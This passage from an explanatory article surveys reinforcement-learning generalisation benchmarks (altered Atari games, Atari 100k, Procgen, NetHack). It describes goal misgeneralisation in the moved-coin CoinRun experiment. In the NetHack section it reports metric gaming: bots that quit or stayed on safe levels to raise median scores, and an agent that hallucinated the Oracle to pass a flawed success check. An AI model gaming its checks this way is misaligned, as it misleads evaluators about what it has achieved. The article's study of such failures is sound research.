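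Their simplest example is *Pong*, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, and agents learn to use its height as a guide to the ball's height. This shortcut is hard to detect by inspecting the network, because maps of the pixels that influence its choices highlight the ball as well as both paddles. In the HackAtari version, the computer's paddle stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15, even though this change should make the opponent easier to beat.

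The researchers tested agents that had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. They also recruited people online, 128 of whom completed the experiment properly. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes. The table shows scores before and after the change. The IMPALA agent has a more complex network than DQN.

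| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| *Kangaroo*, no enemies or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| *Frostbite*, ice floes stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| *Breakout*, red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| *Space Invaders*, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
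| *Star Gunner*, no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in *Bank Heist*, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*, perhaps because they were tired or had settled on a safe route through the old maze. IMPALA was the most robust of the standard agents, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. One exception was a changed version of *Asterix*, where its score rose from 3,543 to 240,218, although random play also scores about nine times as many points in that version.

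The researchers also tested agents that receive the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, which supports the approach of Kansky and colleagues. Gameplay changes still greatly reduced their scores, and in *Kangaroo* without enemies they scored nothing.

### Is the test fair to the agents?

Nobody trained these agents to handle other versions of the games. DQN's training favours whatever raises the score in the game it is playing, and in ordinary *Pong* the opponent's paddle is a good guide to where the ball is. In *Kangaroo*, the player is a mother trying to reach her joey, but punching enemies also earns points. The agents had learned to punch enemies, so removing the enemies took away their source of points.

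The comparison also favours people. They could learn during their 15 minutes on the changed version, while the agents' networks were frozen. They always played the changed version last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. As beginners, they also had more room to improve, since their scores on the original games were often far below the agents'. These advantages don't explain why DQN scored 19 points in a version of *Kangaroo* where beginners averaged 2,431.

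Further training would help the agents, but slowly. Farebrother and colleagues gave their trained DQN more training on the new versions. In *Freeway* with heavier traffic, it scored 2.9 after 10 million more frames and 22.5 after 50 million. An agent that started from scratch reached only 7.5 after 100 million, so the earlier training had helped. But 10 million frames is about 46 hours of play, compared with 15 minutes for the people. In *Hero*, the earlier training seems to have hindered learning. The agent scored 497 after 50 million more frames, while one that started from scratch averaged 1,425, though its results varied widely between runs.

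The reply is right that the agents did what their training rewarded, but that is also why a high score on the training version is poor evidence that an agent has learned the rules of a game. Researchers had expected more from the agents. When Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN in *Nature*, they wrote that agents must "generalize past experience to new situations".

### Two hours of practice: Atari 100k

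An agent that has barely begun to adjust to heavier traffic after 46 hours learns slowly by human standards. Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures learning speed directly by limiting an agent to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. At four frames per action, this is 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, close to the human tester's practice time and one five-hundredth of DQN's. The games don't require advanced exploration or memory, so *Montezuma's Revenge* is not among them.

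One way to learn from so little experience is to build a model of the game. SimPLe, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced alongside the test, learns to predict the next screen and then practises on the screens it predicts. EfficientZero (2021), which is based on MuZero, plans ahead with a learned model and was the first agent to pass the average human score on this test. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, held the record in mid-2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025).

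BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a 2023 agent distantly descended from DQN, does not use such a model. It learns far more from each step than DQN does. It works best with eight network updates per step, 32 times as many as DQN, which updates once every four steps. Its network is also much larger, and a large network that trains repeatedly on so little data tends to overfit. To counter this, BBF regularly resets part of the network and keeps the weights small. It also trains the network to predict its own internal description of future screens, so the agent can learn even when it earns no points.

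*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) gives BBF a mean human-normalised score of 225%, an interquartile mean of 104.5% and a median of 92%, where 100% is human level. BBF beat the human tester in 12 of the 26 games.

Several papers from 2026 report results on the test:

- Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the estimates of five BBF networks, which raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96%. They used two updates per step to save computing time, which is why their score for BBF is lower than the published one. A single network of about the same total size did worse than the original, at 72%.
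- *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110% for one model that covers all the games, compared with 114% for STORM, an earlier agent.
- *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean of 93% for its new method and 125% for DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game.

The new methods in these three papers all score below BBF's published results, though Feigenbaum and colleagues might have matched BBF with more updates per step.

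*Boxing* inflates DreamerV3's mean, as it did DQN's. DreamerV3 scored 82 points in the game, which is 683% of the human level by the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* and accounts for about a fifth of its overall mean. After nearly two hours of play, DreamerV3 had not learned to get the chicken across the road in *Freeway* and scored zero. The beginners in the HackAtari study averaged 18 crossings after 10 to 15 minutes of practice.

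Atari 100k counts only experience in the game, so an agent can make up for a lack of practice with more computation. The five-network version of BBF, for example, needed about eight times as much processor time as the original. Using more computation to reduce practice makes sense for a robot, because each trial is slow and might break something, but it does not mean that the agent learns the way a person does.

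### What people know before they start

After two hours of practice, a person has more experience to draw on than a network that started with random weights, and people rely heavily on what they already know. When Dubey and colleagues redrew a key-and-door game to hide all the visual cues about objects, players died 40 times on average instead of 3, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

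The players' routes show that they relied on what the objects looked like. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, although nobody had told them the goal. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. Misleading pictures slowed players more than plain blocks did. Players took 6.1 minutes when coins and ice creams replaced the enemy and spikes, and the key and door were drawn as dangers, compared with 4.3 minutes with plain blocks.

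Dubey and colleagues used a learning agent on a smaller game to check whether redrawing a game makes it harder to see. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could be climbed made no significant difference to the agent. It needed nearly twice as many steps when the ladders and platforms no longer looked alike, probably because a convolutional network has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things the same way.

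Visual knowledge explains only part of the human advantage. With every visual cue hidden, players needed 20 minutes to finish the game. That is about 60,000 key inputs, based on the roughly 3,000 a minute that people made in the first, smaller game. The agent needed about 4 million to finish a smaller game. Even with the cues hidden, the players still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves the character left. Turning the game on its side or reversing the keys raised the average time from 1.8 minutes to about 3. When the researchers combined reversed gravity and scrambled keys with the hidden cues, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

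People also seem to learn differently. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* describes human players as building a theory of the game, and its program EMPA works on the same principle. EMPA starts with general assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. It considers possible rules for the game and updates the probability of each after every observation. It then seeks out objects whose effects are still uncertain, and uses the rules it has found to plan. EMPA can therefore learn from one collision that an object is deadly, while DQN would need many deaths. This is probably why EMPA came much closer to human learning speed than ordinary learning agents did.

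Prior knowledge can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues built a simple game with a robot, a princess and several rewards hidden in what looked like empty space. All thirty players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that pressed keys at random collected almost four times as much reward. Atari's programmers wrote their games for human customers and had little reason to mislead them in this way, so Atari 100k gives people an advantage unrelated to how fast they learn.

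## CoinRun and Procgen: unseen levels of a known game

Researchers who test agents on altered Atari games have only a few versions of each game, because a programmer has to write every version by hand. In 2018, the AI company OpenAI released CoinRun, a platform game in which an algorithm can generate billions of levels. A year later it released Procgen, a set of 16 such games. Researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. They can also vary the number of training levels to find out how many an agent needs before it learns the game instead of memorising the levels.

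### From a seed to a level

The program generates each level from a whole number called a seed. It turns the seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random but are always the same for that seed, and uses them to set the level's features. Seed 57, for example, always produces the same level, which differs from the one for seed 58. In CoinRun, the program first sets a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how many obstacles they contain.

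The rules are the same in every level. The agent starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting a saw or an enemy or falling into a chasm. The coin is the only reward. A level ends when the agent takes the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

Researchers split the levels by seed, using some seeds for training and others for testing. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* uses the standard split for Procgen's easy setting, with seeds 0 to 199 for training and an unlimited number from 200 onwards for testing. The network does not learn during the test. Both sets come from the same generator, so the test levels are no harder on average, and a lower score on them is a sign of overfitting.

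An earlier benchmark split the levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games in a similar way, but it had so few levels that agents struggled to generalise and researchers found it hard to measure progress.

### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels and others on an unlimited supply. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains the policy alongside a critic that predicts total future reward. When the agent does better than the critic predicted, PPO makes the agent's actions more likely. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

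Every agent trained for 256 million steps, regardless of the number of training levels. The table shows the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five repetitions. The small network has the same three convolutional layers as DQN, and the larger one comes from the IMPALA agent.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
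|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the generalisation gap was about 33 percentage points for both networks. With 4,000 levels, the larger network had closed most of the gap, while the small one still had a gap of 12 points. The larger network's advantage is perhaps surprising, since it has more capacity to memorise. An even larger version of the IMPALA network did better, but further increases in size helped less and less.

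Cobbe and colleagues then tried to reduce the gap without adding levels, using the larger network and 500 training levels. They tested two methods that Farebrother and colleagues had tried on Atari. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, helped a little, and penalising large weights helped more. Data augmentation, which covers random rectangles of each picture with random colours so that the network cannot depend on any one patch of the screen, also raised scores on new levels. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer to a standard range. Combining these two methods with the weight penalty was only slightly better than using the best of the three alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

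Randomness during training helped more than any of these methods, although the agents trained with it also trained for twice as long. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones worked as well as rewarding the policy for varying its choices. Either change probably takes the agent off its usual path, so it sees more of each level. However, randomness does not reliably prevent memorisation. Cobbe and colleagues cite experiments in which agents often memorised generated mazes despite sticky actions.

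The number of training levels an agent needs also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues tested a maze game in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it and has to remember where it has been. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99% of those but 87% of new ones. With 64,000 training mazes, the gap fell below one percentage point.

### Procgen's games and settings

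CoinRun is only one game, so its results might not hold elsewhere. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, added 15 more to make Procgen:

- **Platform games:** *CoinRun*, *Jumper*, *Climber* and *Ninja*.
- **Mazes:** *Maze*, in which a mouse looks for cheese; *Heist*, in which a thief needs coloured keys to reach a gem; and *Chaser*, which resembles *Ms. Pac-Man*.
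- **Shooting and throwing games:** *StarPilot*, *BossFight*, *CaveFlyer*, *Plunder* and *Dodgeball*.
- **Other games:** *Miner*, in which a robot digs for diamonds under falling boulders; *Leaper*, in which the player crosses roads and a river; *BigFish*, in which a fish eats smaller fish and grows; and *FruitBot*, in which a robot collects fruit and avoids other objects.

In every game, the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and has the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in certain games. The generator also varies the backgrounds and the look of the objects. Some levels may be unsolvable, but Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% can be solved.

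There are two difficulty settings. The easy one exists mainly for researchers with less computing power.

| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels in the generalisation test | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps per game | 200 million | 25 million |
| Graphics processor time per game | About 24 hours | About 3 hours |

Researchers can also measure learning speed by training and testing an agent on the full range of levels, so that there is no fixed training set to memorise.

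### The normalised return

As with Atari, the scores need rescaling before anyone can average them across games. Cobbe and colleagues use this formula:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R is the agent's average score. R_min is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, and R_max is approximately the highest achievable score. In most games, R_max follows from the rules. In *StarPilot* and *FruitBot*, it is the score PPO reached after 8 billion steps, when its play looked close to perfect.

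On the easy setting of *BigFish*, R_min is 1 and R_max is 40. A PPO agent that scores 3.7 on unseen levels has a normalised return of (3.7 − 1) / (40 − 1), or 0.07. One of the better agents from 2020 scored 14.3, which gives 0.34.

Many papers instead divide an agent's score by PPO's. The same 14.3 points are 386% on this scale, but only a third of the way to the maximum on the other. Unlike the usual Atari scale, neither uses human scores as a baseline, so 100% does not mean human level.

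### What more levels change

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game at the hard setting. Agents overfitted badly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on unseen levels.

In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. This is unusual in machine learning, where a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to the mix of difficulties, since a larger set contains more easy levels, where an agent can learn skills that help with the hard ones. When they trained PPO on a single difficult level in each of eight games, it never earned a reward because it could not find the goal by chance.

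Cobbe and colleagues also imitated the way Atari agents train. An agent played a fixed sequence of levels, moving to the next when it completed one and returning to the first when it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, and its rising score looked like progress. When the levels came in a random order, its score fell sharply, and the researchers concluded that it had learned almost nothing general about the game.

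Success on Atari did not carry over well to Procgen either. DQN's network was so small that it learned almost nothing. Rainbow, which had doubled the human tester's median score on Atari, learned nothing useful with its usual settings. After Cobbe and colleagues adjusted it, Rainbow beat PPO in several games but was much less consistent.

### Three ways to raise scores on unseen levels

Training on thousands of levels closes the gap between scores on training levels and unseen ones, but the standard test allows only 200 or 500 levels for training. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to help agents learn more from each level.

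*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) changes how the agent's next training level is chosen. PPO normally picks levels at random, so it spends much of its time on levels that are already easy or still far too hard. The new method scores each level by how wrong the critic's predictions were the last time the agent played it, and favors those with high scores. The predictions are accurate on levels where the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, and least accurate on levels it is just learning to solve.

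The method picks a level with this probability:

P(level) = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_age

P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where rank 1 is the level with the largest errors. P_age favours levels the agent has not played recently, whose scores are out of date. On Procgen, both β and ρ were 0.1. The second-ranked level therefore has a weight of (1/2)^10, about a thousandth of the first, so the method concentrates on the top-ranked level until its score changes.

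This method raised the average score on unseen levels to 128% of PPO's. In a separate set of simple grid worlds, it chose harder levels as the agent improved, as Jiang and colleagues had expected. An agent trained with the method on 6,000 of these levels outscored one trained on levels drawn at random from about 4 billion.

Another method addresses overfitting that arises because the policy and the critic usually share most of their layers, a cause identified by Raileanu and Fergus (2021) in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared two levels of *Ninja* that begin with the same arrangement of objects but have different backgrounds. The correct action in both is to move right, but a PPO agent took 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. Because the 10-point reward comes at the end, the starting positions are worth about 9.8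 and 9.5 with a discount factor of 0.999.

The critic can predict this difference only by recognising the level, for example by its background colour. The shared layers then learn to detect backgrounds, and the policy may come to depend on them too. Raileanu and Fergus found evidence for this when they trained PPO on 200 to 10,000 levels of *Plunder* and *Maze*. Agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics but did better on new levels.

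Giving the policy its own network does not work on its own, because the policy's training signal is too noisy for the network to learn what matters on the screen. Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the policy network to predict the advantage of each action as well, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. The advantage depends much less on the length of the level. Their full method, IDAAC, also discourages the policy network from recording how far through a level the agent is. They compared IDAAC with several other methods on all 16 games, setting PPO's score to 100%.

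| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized Level Replay | 107% | 128% |
| UCB-DrAC, which uses altered pictures | 119% | 140% |
| PPG, which also separates policy and critic | 145% | 152% |
| IDAAC | 132% | 164% |

PPG did best on the training levels but IDAAC did best on the unseen ones, so a test without held-out levels would have ranked PPG first. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, level replay combined with UCB-DrAC reached 176%. UCB-DrAC alone scored 130% in those experiments and 140% in the other set of results, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

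Better exploration is a third approach. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated it in a grid of 25 squares. During training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach the next corner along the same edge. In the test, it started from a corner on the opposite edge. An agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions did worse in the test, and its results varied widely between runs. An agent that favoured moves it had rarely tried found the best route from the new corner reliably. Similarly, in *BigFish*, an agent that has explored widely can recover when an unseen level puts it in a position that good play on the training levels would have avoided.

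EDE trains several estimates of each action's value and explores where they differ, since a difference suggests that the agent has more to learn there. Its median score was nearly three times that of the best earlier method based on DQN, and its mean score was close to IDAAC's. The extra estimates require more computation.

### Reading the gap, and Procgen in 2025 and 2026

A small generalisation gap can result from poor play: an agent that presses keys at random has no gap, because it plays equally badly on all levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore compared trained agents with random play on the same levels. In *Heist*, after 25 million training steps, an agent scored 6.94 on its training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels, agents trained for 8 million steps did no better than random play, and the longer training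 brought no improvement.

The way an agent picks its actions during the test can also change its score. It can sample actions according to the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. In *Miner*, the same trained policies scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 without it, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most likely action may repeat a failing move, while some randomness lets it escape. These agents had only a third of the usual training, so their policies did not yet strongly favour any one action.

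Keshari also inspected the code behind 12 Procgen projects. All 11 that tested on unseen levels sampled from the agent's action probabilities, but 9 of them did so without an explicit setting in the test code. Six reported a running average collected during training instead of testing the finished agent. These practices make small differences between papers harder to interpret, though they don't show that the published results are wrong.

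PPO still overfits. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes significant differences between its training and test scores in every Procgen game. Several recent papers use the benchmark to study one part of an agent:

- *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) tested networks that learn to ignore most of the picture. They beat networks that attend to all of it in most games. An ordinary convolutional network was sometimes surprisingly strong, for example in *Chaser*, but very inconsistent.
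- *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) used recorded play from 200 levels to build a learned model of a game, trained agents inside the model and then tested them on unseen levels of the real game.
- *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) tested whether agents learn better with separate critics, but measured the results on the 200 training levels. Its scores are therefore evidence about learning, not generalisation.

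*Stack more levels* (2026) repeated the CoinRun experiment with Mario levels. It trained three kinds of agents, specialising in running, collecting coins or killing enemies, and tested each on 1,000 unseen levels with one life per level. Going from 100 training levels to 50,000 raised the runner's success rate from 9% to 65% and the collector's from 20% to 86%. The killer peaked at 82% with 10,000 levels and fell to 68% with 50,000. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so with 50,000 levels they had less practice on each. Fighting enemies is riskier than running past them and may take more practice.

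### The coin that moved

An agent that completes 98% of unseen CoinRun levels has clearly learned to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to test whether such an agent has also learned to collect it.

Researchers trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and taking it earned 10 points. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin and went to the end of the level.

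Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent's abilities carry over to a new situation, but it uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for collecting the coin. But in training, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level always happened together, so the agent could not tell which one earned the reward. Running right is probably also easier to learn than finding a small object.

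They then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels made the agents far more likely to collect a moved coin, and larger shares helped more. Because an agent can hit the coin by accident, they also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end got it slightly more often than this, so those agents were not completely indifferent to the coin.

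To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to those values. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, even though the critic's values were used to train the policy.

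Similar failures appeared in three variations on other Procgen games:

- A mouse that had always found its cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.
- An agent that had trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed the colour and not the shape.
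- An agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

In the second case, it is debatable whether the agent made a mistake. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and a person might also have chosen the gem. The same defence applies to CoinRun, where the agent did what had always worked. But a developer who trains a system on a correct reward and sees it succeed on thousands of new levels could easily conclude that it is pursuing the intended goal.

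A network that runs right may not have a goal in any meaningful sense. Langosco and colleagues propose a test of whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by simple rules without one. They applied it to example paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to a path that led efficiently to the wrong place, and 7% to one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the claim that the agent has a goal rests on its observed behaviour.

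AI safety researchers often cite the moved-coin experiment because a capable system with the wrong goal could do more harm than an incompetent one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses it to show that specifying the right reward is not enough. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), some methods that normally improve generalisation could make the problem worse, because an agent that plans better would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

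### New levels from the same generator

In the standard version of CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of every unseen level too, so an agent that has learned only to run right and survive can get a perfect score. Langosco and colleagues had to change the level generator to discover what their agents had learned, even though they had trained them on ten times as many levels as Procgen agents generally need to close the gap between training and test scores.

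This limit applies to every Procgen game. The test levels are new combinations of the same kinds of platforms, enemies and rewards, so they measure interpolation, which is performance within the range of variety the agent trained on. Extrapolation beyond that range is a separate ability. Cobbe and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Justesen and colleagues that varied the difficulty between training and test levels and found that agents regularly overfitted to the kind of levels they trained on. The agents' performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had made their training levels.

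## NetHack: a long game generated afresh each time

A CoinRun level has a handful of rules and lasts 1,000 steps at most. NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, also generates its levels by algorithm, but a win takes tens of thousands of turns and a working knowledge of hundreds of items and monsters. When researchers turned it into a benchmark in 2020, they thought machine learning would not win it reliably in the foreseeable future. A language model won a game in September 2026. The model could consult the game's source code, and human players also rely heavily on written guides, so a new dungeon is far from a wholly unfamiliar test.

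### How the game works

The player controls a hero in a dungeon of more than 50 levels. The hero has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, carry it back to the top, get through five extremely difficult final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this ascending. The screen is a grid of text characters. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

Every new game has a new dungeon. The overall plan is similar, but the layout of the levels and the positions of many landmarks change, and chance affects events such as fights. Death is permanent, so a player who dies starts again at the top of a different dungeon. This defeats methods that depend on repetition. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Go-Explore, a program that did very well on *Montezuma's Revenge* by memorising the moves that led to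 promising places and returning there to explore further. This approach fails in NetHack because the next game does not contain the same places.

Experts usually need tens of thousands of turns to win, and an average win can take hundreds of thousands. According to *Dungeons and Data* (2022), NetHack games last ten to a hundred times as long as games of the strategy game *StarCraft II*.

NetHack has over 450 items and 580 types of monster, and many of them affect one another. To get past Medusa, for instance, the hero has to cross water, which rusts metal armour and erases scrolls, and a kraken may drag the hero under. A can of grease protects against all of this, but a cursed can makes the hero's hands so slippery that the weapon falls. Medusa's gaze kills instantly unless the hero wears a towel as a blindfold, and a mirror turns the gaze back on her. An agent that learns by trial and error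 would have to reach Medusa many times to learn this, and few games get that far. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) notes that people often need years for their first win, even with the NetHack Wiki.

### The NetHack Learning Environment

Küttler and colleagues built an interface that lets learning programs play NetHack 3.6.6 with its rules unchanged. The agent receives a grid of 21 by 79 symbols, each of which can be any of 5,991 monsters, items and dungeon features. It also receives the hero's health, hunger and other statistics, a list of possessions, and the latest message from the game. It can take 93 actions, of which 16 are movements and the rest are commands such as eating, kicking, reading and praying. The environment runs about as fast as the Atari suite, so training for a billion steps is practical.

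Because winning was so far off, the researchers defined seven smaller tasks: finding the stairs down, finding them with the agent's pet alongside, eating, collecting gold, exploring, finding a character called the Oracle, and raising the in-game score. They trained agents for a billion steps on each task, separately for four kinds of hero.

| Task | Monk | Valkyrie | Wizard | Tourist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
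| Find the stairs down | 77% | 75% | 80% | 50% |
| Find them with the pet | 62% | 63% | 67% | 26% |
| In-game score | 748 | 573 | 314 | 11 |

The agents learned to kick in locked doors and to search walls for hidden passages, which surprised the researchers because both use up time or health before they bring any reward. Agents trained on the score and playing as monks reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. Agents found the Oracle in only one game, when a Valkyrie got lucky.

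A novelty bonus, similar in purpose to Agent57's, raised the monk's success rate at finding the stairs by about 14 percentage points but lowered the wizard's by 13. Küttler and colleagues doubt that such bonuses will be enough for the full game. An agent in NetHack constantly encounters new things, so novelty is a poor guide to where it should go.

They also repeated the main Procgen experiment, limiting the number of training seeds and testing on 100 unseen ones. With at least 1,000 training seeds, the generalisation gap was narrow. The agents were no longer memorising dungeons, but they still played badly by human standards.

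The researchers would call NetHack solved when an agent can ascend ten times in a row on unseen seeds, with the hero's role, race, alignment and gender drawn at random. The agent may not reload saved positions or manipulate the random numbers. An agent would need to win about 93% of its games to have an even chance of ten straight wins. The longest human streak at the time was 61 wins, but human players could choose their heroes.

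### Why hand-written bots beat learned agents

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a NetHack competition in 2021, open to learned agents and hand-written programs. It had 483 entrants, who made 631 submissions over 144 days. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. In the final phase, they ran each submission for 4,096 games with varied heroes.

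No entry won a game, so the median score decided the ranking. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-written bots took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry with a neural network. Even RAPH used its network only for fighting and relied on hand-written rules for everything else. The learned agents had still improved to nearly five times the median of the 2020 agents.

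AutoAscend consists of modules that its programmers called strategies. Each handles a type of behaviour, often over many keystrokes, and stops when something more urgent comes up. For example, the bot switches from exploring to fighting when it detects a monster, and from fighting to healing in an emergency.

In a fight, the bot chooses among 34 options. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth", a word that keeps many monsters away. The bot scores each option with a formula and takes the one with the highest score. The programmers took the damage calculations from NetHack's source code and the wiki.

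The bot has separate rules for food. It eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none and it is hungry, it eats rations it has collected. If it is fainting from hunger, it prays, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer. Other modules identify unknown items from their shop prices, solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and dip long swords in fountains to get the magic sword Excalibur. An agent learning by trial and error would have to dip swords for no immediate reward before it could discover how to get Excalibur.

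Learned agents also had trouble with the controls. Throwing an item takes three keys, for the command, the item and the direction, and the same key can mean different things at different moments. One of the starter agents offered to entrants often got stuck in menus. The Kakao Brain team reorganised the keys into types of action, directions and items, and trained separate policies for five of the harder roles, each for 10 billion steps. But the network still had to learn long plans from rewards that might arrive thousands of moves later. Nobody had a good way to give it the wiki's information about armour or monsters, whereas AutoAscend's programmers could write that information into the code.

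The result was a defeat for reinforcement learning but hardly evidence of a more intelligent program, because people who knew NetHack supplied AutoAscend's skill and the program did not learn the game itself. Chollet warned that a score can conceal this kind of human contribution.

### Points without progress

NetHack awards points for killing monsters, collecting gold, identifying items and going deeper. The average winning game scores 6.98 million, but some experts try to win with the lowest score they can, and a player can win with as few as 12,200 points. The bot AutoAscend never came close to winning, but in about one in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, one of the easier roles, it scored over 30,000, more than twice that minimum.

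Ranking by the median made this worse. To raise the median, a team had to improve the scores of its weaker heroes, and some bots did so by keeping them on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. This protects a weak hero such as the Tourist but makes little progress toward the amulet, and a hero who does not explore eventually runs out of food. Some bots also quit a game once it had passed a certain score, to save time for other games. Two leading entries showed signs of this, and quitting was the most common end to their games, at 44% and 46%. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future competitions should reward milestones in the game instead.

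Milestones can also give misleading results. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Klissarov and colleagues on the Oracle task, which the first agents had failed. They used a language model's assessments of apparent progress to reward a learning agent, which then reached an unprecedented success rate of 40%. The agent had learned to take a drug and hallucinate. The success check tested only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the hero, so a hallucinated Oracle also counted.

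### What language models knew and what they did

Language models, unlike the learned agents of 2021, have been trained on a great deal of text about NetHack. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) presented the first agent to play the game using a language model that had not been trained to play it. Later that year, *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) included NetHack as the hardest part of a test for language models and for models that also accept images.

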